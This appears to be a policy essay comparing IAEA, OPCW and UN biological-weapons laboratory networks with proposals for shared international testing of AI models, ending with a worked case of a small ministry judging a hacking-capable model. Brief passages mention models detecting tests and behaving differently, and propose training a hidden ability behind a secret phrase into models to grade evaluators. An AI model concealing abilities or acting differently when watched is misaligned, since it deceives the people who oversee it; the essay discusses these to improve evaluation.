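The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors take samples of declared uranium and plutonium to confirm that states have what they say they have. They also take environmental samples, often by wiping surfaces with cotton swipes, to pick up stray particles that could reveal undeclared work.

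The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, receives and screens every swipe sample, according to an older agency fact sheet. Staff replace the sample's origin with a code so that the laboratories testing it should not know which country it came from. Those laboratories measure the mix of isotopes (forms of an element with different masses), and the agency's analysts compare the results with the state's declaration.

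The IAEA's central laboratory analyses nearly all the nuclear material samples but can handle at most 20% of the environmental ones, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). A network of 25 laboratories from twelve member states and the European Commission analyses the rest. The number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year, while the network hardly grew. At least 480 environmental samples a year go to outside laboratories, more than the IAEA's total ten years earlier. Processing a sample took a month longer on average than in 2019. A new laboratory typically needs two to five years to qualify.

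Even an agency with its own laboratory therefore depends on a dozen member states for most of this work. The central laboratory still lets it screen and code samples and, to some extent, check results itself.

States without a nuclear laboratory lose little under this system, because the agency does the sampling, testing and evaluation. In 2024 it drew conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It drew none about the other 15 because of the terms of their agreements, not because they lacked chemists. Those states had an old type of agreement, meant for states with little or no nuclear material, that limits what the agency can check.

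Laboratory tests can show that a material is present, but governments still have to decide what to do about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places in Iran that inspectors visited in 2019 and 2020. Years later, according to a statement published by the IAEA, its head told the governing board that the agency was still seeking an explanation.

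The agency also has a much larger network for measuring radioactivity in the environment. The IAEA's *Analytical Laboratories for the Measurement of Environmental Radioactivity (ALMERA) Network* (2026) lists 201 member laboratories in 90 countries, plus two of the agency's own. The IAEA says it trains their staff and helps countries meet ISO/IEC 17025. Keeping the networks separate lets the agency help many laboratories without lowering the standard for results that could support an accusation. AI institutes could do the same, with an open network for training and a smaller one for findings that governments act on.

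### The biological roster

If a government reports that someone has used biological weapons, the UN Secretary-General can order an investigation. The General Assembly established this mechanism in 1987, and it is still the only international way to investigate such a claim. It has no permanent investigators and no central laboratory. Governments nominate national laboratories to a roster, and the head of each mission chooses among them. Spiez Laboratory's *UNSGM Designated Laboratories Workshop Report* (2025) describes a decade of Swiss-hosted meetings held to make the roster usable.

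A laboratory must sign a technical arrangement with the UN before it can receive a sample, and it will probably have to do so within a few days of the request. The arrangement covers escorts, storage, secrecy and reporting, and parts of it may need approval from ministries. Swiss and American experts have therefore drafted a model text that governments can study in advance. Participants at the 2025 workshop also thought a hub laboratory could be useful for processing and splitting samples, which the IAEA and the OPCW can have their own laboratories do.

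Several member states organise the practice exercises, so no single government writes all the tests. Germany has funded the RefBio programme since 2017, with exercises on bacteria, viruses and toxins each year. Denmark and Sweden have run exercises on genetic data, and China organised two, in 2022 and 2024.

Laboratories' results depend on how much detail the organisers ask for. In the latest exercise on plague, 30 laboratories from 19 countries took part and most identified the bacterium. Of the 19 laboratories that tried to identify the strain in live samples, five failed. With killed samples, only 53–60% succeeded. Identifying the strain can help investigators tell an attack from a natural outbreak. In earlier exercises, some laboratories produced a perfect genome sequence but missed important information in it, so they needed expertise more than equipment.

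RefBio told participants which germ to look for until 2025, but planned to stop doing so in 2026. Matching a sample to a list of known agents may miss an engineered germ that differs from every known one but causes a similar disease. Spiez Laboratory suggests that laboratories may need to combine list-based methods with tests of what an agent does. AI evaluators already test what models can do, so the two fields may come to share some problems.

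A network without a centre costs little to start, but it is easily neglected. A member state held the first training course for the mechanism's field experts in 2009, 22 years after the mechanism was created, and work on the laboratory network began only in 2015. Africa and Latin America are still underrepresented, and newcomers have to catch up with exercises that get harder over time. Organisers also expect funding to become scarcer.

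### Proposals for AI

Several proposals take the IAEA as their model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests building an agency from the existing institutes. The institutes would run evaluations, harmonise their methods and perhaps specialise, with one studying the internal workings of models and another testing whether they help people do dangerous biology. Specialisation would ease the shortage of experts, but other governments might then rely on a single institute for each area.

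In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested a US-led body with China as a member. It could start by linking the American testing centre with the other institutes, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Lehane argued the United States could use its lead in AI to make systems safer everywhere. White House officials had already indicated they would reject global governance of AI.

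In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse models' capabilities impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The offer resembles the nuclear bargain, in which states accept inspections in return for help with peaceful technology. A weak state would get expert findings, but it might hesitate to dispute them if it could lose access to the models.

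A body made up of national institutes would lack the IAEA's right to inspect unless governments gave it new powers, because neither the American centre nor Britain's institute can demand a model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that evaluating another country's models could build trust and slow a race, and that evaluations track progress in capabilities more directly than compute thresholds do. Rival states would also want proof that each other's tests were properly conducted, which the paper treats as a separate problem.

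In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose that the United Nations lead. They accept that smaller groups of governments can set technical standards faster, but argue that only the UN can bring every government together with companies and the public. Their plan includes a common framework for testing frontier models, templates for mutual recognition and regional hubs with shared computing power. They cite figures showing that more than 150 countries have none of the data centres that companies use for AI work, so a hub may be the only practical place for many governments to run large tests.

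The forum they would use is weak, since it does not negotiate treaties and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that it held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends a more modest goal that Costa Rica suggested there, which is for willing states to agree by 2027 on shared terms, comparable risk classifications and multilingual evaluation methods. This would give states common test materials but no test results.

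Other proposals would put testers closer to the countries that need them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes an African institute that would test locally developed models and secure enough computing power to evaluate frontier ones. It found evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in only 11 of 41 African countries. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) argues that a permanent regional task force would be faster than waiting for national bodies, which recent plans expect to take a year or more to set up. National units could take over local testing as they matured.

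A regional institute could do useful work on African languages and on the products that African governments buy. It would still need the developers' cooperation to test closed frontier models. The University of Cape Town and a partner launched an African hub for AI safety in September 2025 (Tech Africa News, *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety*, 2025), but its stated aims are research, training and influence on policy.

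According to Asia Times, China has also promised cooperation centres for several regions, including Africa and Southeast Asia, as part of an AI body that 29 countries founded in July 2026. If these centres and a US-led forum both evaluated models, a weak state might receive conflicting findings and be unable to check either.

Mutual recognition would need the fewest new institutions, because accreditation bodies already assess one another and accept each other's accreditation under international arrangements. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' capacity for cross-border AI enforcement partly by their membership of such an arrangement. Bills in Nigeria and Kenya would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

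The same survey found that governments tend to name the same evaluation mechanisms but differ on whether they state thresholds. Two states could therefore accept each other's scores without agreeing on the point at which a score matters. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) identifies two more obstacles. Legal systems require different kinds of evidence, and evaluators' methods vary so much that outsiders struggle to verify or reproduce the results.

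### How a model differs from a chemical sample

| | Chemical sample | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The inspector, after taking it | The developer, unless the weights are public |
| How several testers check it | They split the sample | They need access to the same version |
| Whether it changes | Little, with proper storage | With each update, new tool or changed safeguard |
| What testers compare it with | A certified pure sample | Nothing equivalent |
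| Why they miss something | The trace is faint or unfamiliar | They tried too few times, or elicited its abilities poorly |

AI models should be easier than chemicals to test jointly, because each institute could test a complete copy instead of a share of one sample. But developers rarely hand over copies, so evaluators usually send their questions to a model on the developer's computers. The developer may then see the questions and could train later models on them, so evaluators have to keep writing new ones.

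A finding on a model should identify the exact version, its tools and its safeguards, and should expire after a fixed period or a major change. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a registry that institutes in several countries would jointly maintain. It would record which of a model's safety claims an institute had audited, and with what restrictions. An official could then look up one claim without interpreting a whole system card.

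The paper is mainly about the possibility that a model will detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem chemists do not have. The developer can also see how the model behaves in ordinary use, while regulators may see only the test results.

The lack of a reference standard affects every comparison between institutes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes part of this problem to evaluators' neglect of metrology, the science of measurement.

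Institutes could partly make up for this by agreeing on one open-weight reference model and testing it, unchanged, alongside every new model. If an expert team has shown that the reference model can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks, an institute that gets only 40% from it knows that its method is weak and that it should distrust a low score for the new model.

Organisers of a proficiency test could train a known ability into a model, hide it behind a secret phrase and grade institutes on whether they find it. The organisers would then know the right answer, as those running OPCW tests do when they add a chemical to soil. But a planted ability may be easier or harder to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so a good grade would be weaker evidence of an institute's skill than a good grade from the OPCW.

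Shared testing of models also needs a different rule for combining results than the OPCW's two-laboratory rule, which guards against false accusations. In capability testing, a miss is usually the more likely mistake. If two institutes work independently and each has a 60% chance of finding a dangerous ability, both will find it 36% of the time, but at least one will find it 84% of the time. It seems better to treat one well-documented finding as enough to restrict a model, and to let the developer challenge the record of that finding.

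### Objections

Developers worry that outside testers will leak trade secrets. Chemical companies have a similar worry about inspections, and the OPCW says all of its designated laboratories work under strict confidentiality agreements. Many capability tests need only a model's answers, not its weights or training method, although some audits need access to the model's internals. Too much secrecy would defeat the purpose of testing, as with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

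Sharing tests could also spread dangerous material, such as models without safeguards or questions about making a pathogen. Organisers of the biological exercises reduce this risk by using killed germs in some tasks and by having participants look for genetic engineering in computer data instead of live viruses. AI institutes could practise on harmless tasks that need similar skills, while a few secure sites kept the dangerous tasks. Other states would then have to trust those sites on the most serious questions, which is a good reason to have sites in more than one country.

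The states that supply the experts may end up controlling a shared testing system. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each institute did in the three joint AI exercises. The lead institutes ran the models and built the analysis tools. The records do not show Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so money alone does not explain the division of roles, though public documents do not show whether either country chose its role.

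The same study covers twelve African evaluation projects. Only the two teams that controlled both the design of their tests and the resources to run them reached a high level of independence. The study concludes that more access on the same terms would not make participants independent. It recommends that each member lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and get models and computing power directly. It also recommends that members be free to publish separately and to keep using the tools they helped build.

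These conditions would make shared testing fairer, but direct access for every member conflicts with keeping dangerous models at a few sites. One compromise is to give all members direct access to released models and the shared reference model, and limit versions without safeguards to the secure sites. Members without their own site could still help write the dangerous tests and read the full results at the secure sites.

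International testing may also be too slow. Qualifying a nuclear laboratory typically takes at least two years. If a new AI testing laboratory took two years, models' hacking ability would double about five times in the meantime at the pace Britain's institute measured in February 2026. But the IAEA's delays come mainly from having too few laboratories for a growing number of samples. The queue for AI tests would depend on the number of models, not the number of governments asking. A government can also restrict a model provisionally while it waits.

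A shared testing institute looks affordable if enough states contribute. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) puts the average budget of the new AI institutes at $10 million. Twenty states could fund one for $500,000 each, and fifty could match the British institute's budget for about $1.8 million each. The same paper argues that developing countries most lack oversight of AI systems already in use, which these institutes do not monitor. Sharing a frontier institute would leave poor states more money for that oversight.

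Courts may be the hardest to satisfy, because they often want evidence that a local witness can defend. A UN body gathering evidence of crimes in Syria is building case files on chemical attacks in 2015 and 2017. In one case, an impurity in samples from the town of Khan Shaykhun linked the sarin to the Syrian government's production method. Defence lawyers will challenge such evidence years after the analysis, and the laboratory's staff may have to testify.

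Spiez Laboratory advises laboratories to keep records of custody, methods and results. An AI institute would have to keep its transcripts, its settings and a record of exactly which version it tested. National law would also have to allow foreign reports as evidence, and the institute would have to provide a witness. A court may accept less evidence when a company appeals a licence refusal than when a prosecutor seeks a conviction.

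### A state with no evaluators

Suppose a country controls any AI model that can break into a company network without human help. A phone company wants to sell an assistant that runs on a foreign developer's closed model. The communications ministry has two months to decide whether the model is controlled, and its team is a lawyer and two engineers who have never evaluated a model. The figures below are invented.

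With common test materials, the engineers could run 50 shared hacking tasks through an ordinary paid account. The model solves four easy ones, refuses 30 and fails the rest. The refusals are evidence only about its safeguards. The engineers also test the reference model, which solves 35% of the tasks. Experts have shown that it can solve 60%, so the engineers know that their method misses much of what a model can do. They therefore can't clear the model, but four easy successes don't prove that it could break into a network.

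The engineers could also take a graded proficiency test. If they found the planted ability in only two of five practice models, the ministry would learn not to rely on them when they found nothing. The grade would probably arrive after the two months were up, but it would help the ministry decide whom to train or hire before the next application.

A shared institute could analyse a model on request and produce a usable result in time, if the developer gave it access to a version without safeguards. If the institute reported that the model completed a simulated attack in three of ten attempts, a lawyer would still have to decide whether that means the model "can" break into a network, and whether the safeguards on the commercial version make a difference. If the developer refused access, the law could keep the model off the market until the developer agreed. A developer might ignore one small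 country that did this, but it would have a stronger reason to cooperate if thirty countries had the same rule.

Under mutual recognition, the ministry could use tests that foreign institutes had already run. If one institute reports three successes in ten attempts and another reports none, the difference could be due to luck rather than a mistake by either institute. A model with a true success rate of 15% would produce no successes in ten attempts about 20% of the time, and three or more about 18% of the time. If the recognition agreement treats one well-documented success as enough, the ministry can restrict the model.

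The engineers then discover that the phone company's assistant uses a newer version that neither institute has tested, and that the assistant can also run code. The ministry can reasonably assume that the newer version kept the old one's ability, and restrict it until someone tests it. If both institutes had found nothing in the old version, the ministry could not safely assume that the newer one was harmless.

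With binding determinations, the ministry would look up the model on an international list. If national law adopted the list automatically, nobody in the ministry would have to interpret a test. The engineers would still have to find out which model the phone company's assistant actually used, because a seller can easily rename a model. The country might also want to restrict a model that the international body had cleared, so the treaty would have to let members set stricter controls.

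If the body missed a dangerous ability, every member that relied on the list would repeat the mistake. The ministry would therefore need the right to request a new test if anyone saw the model complete an attack.
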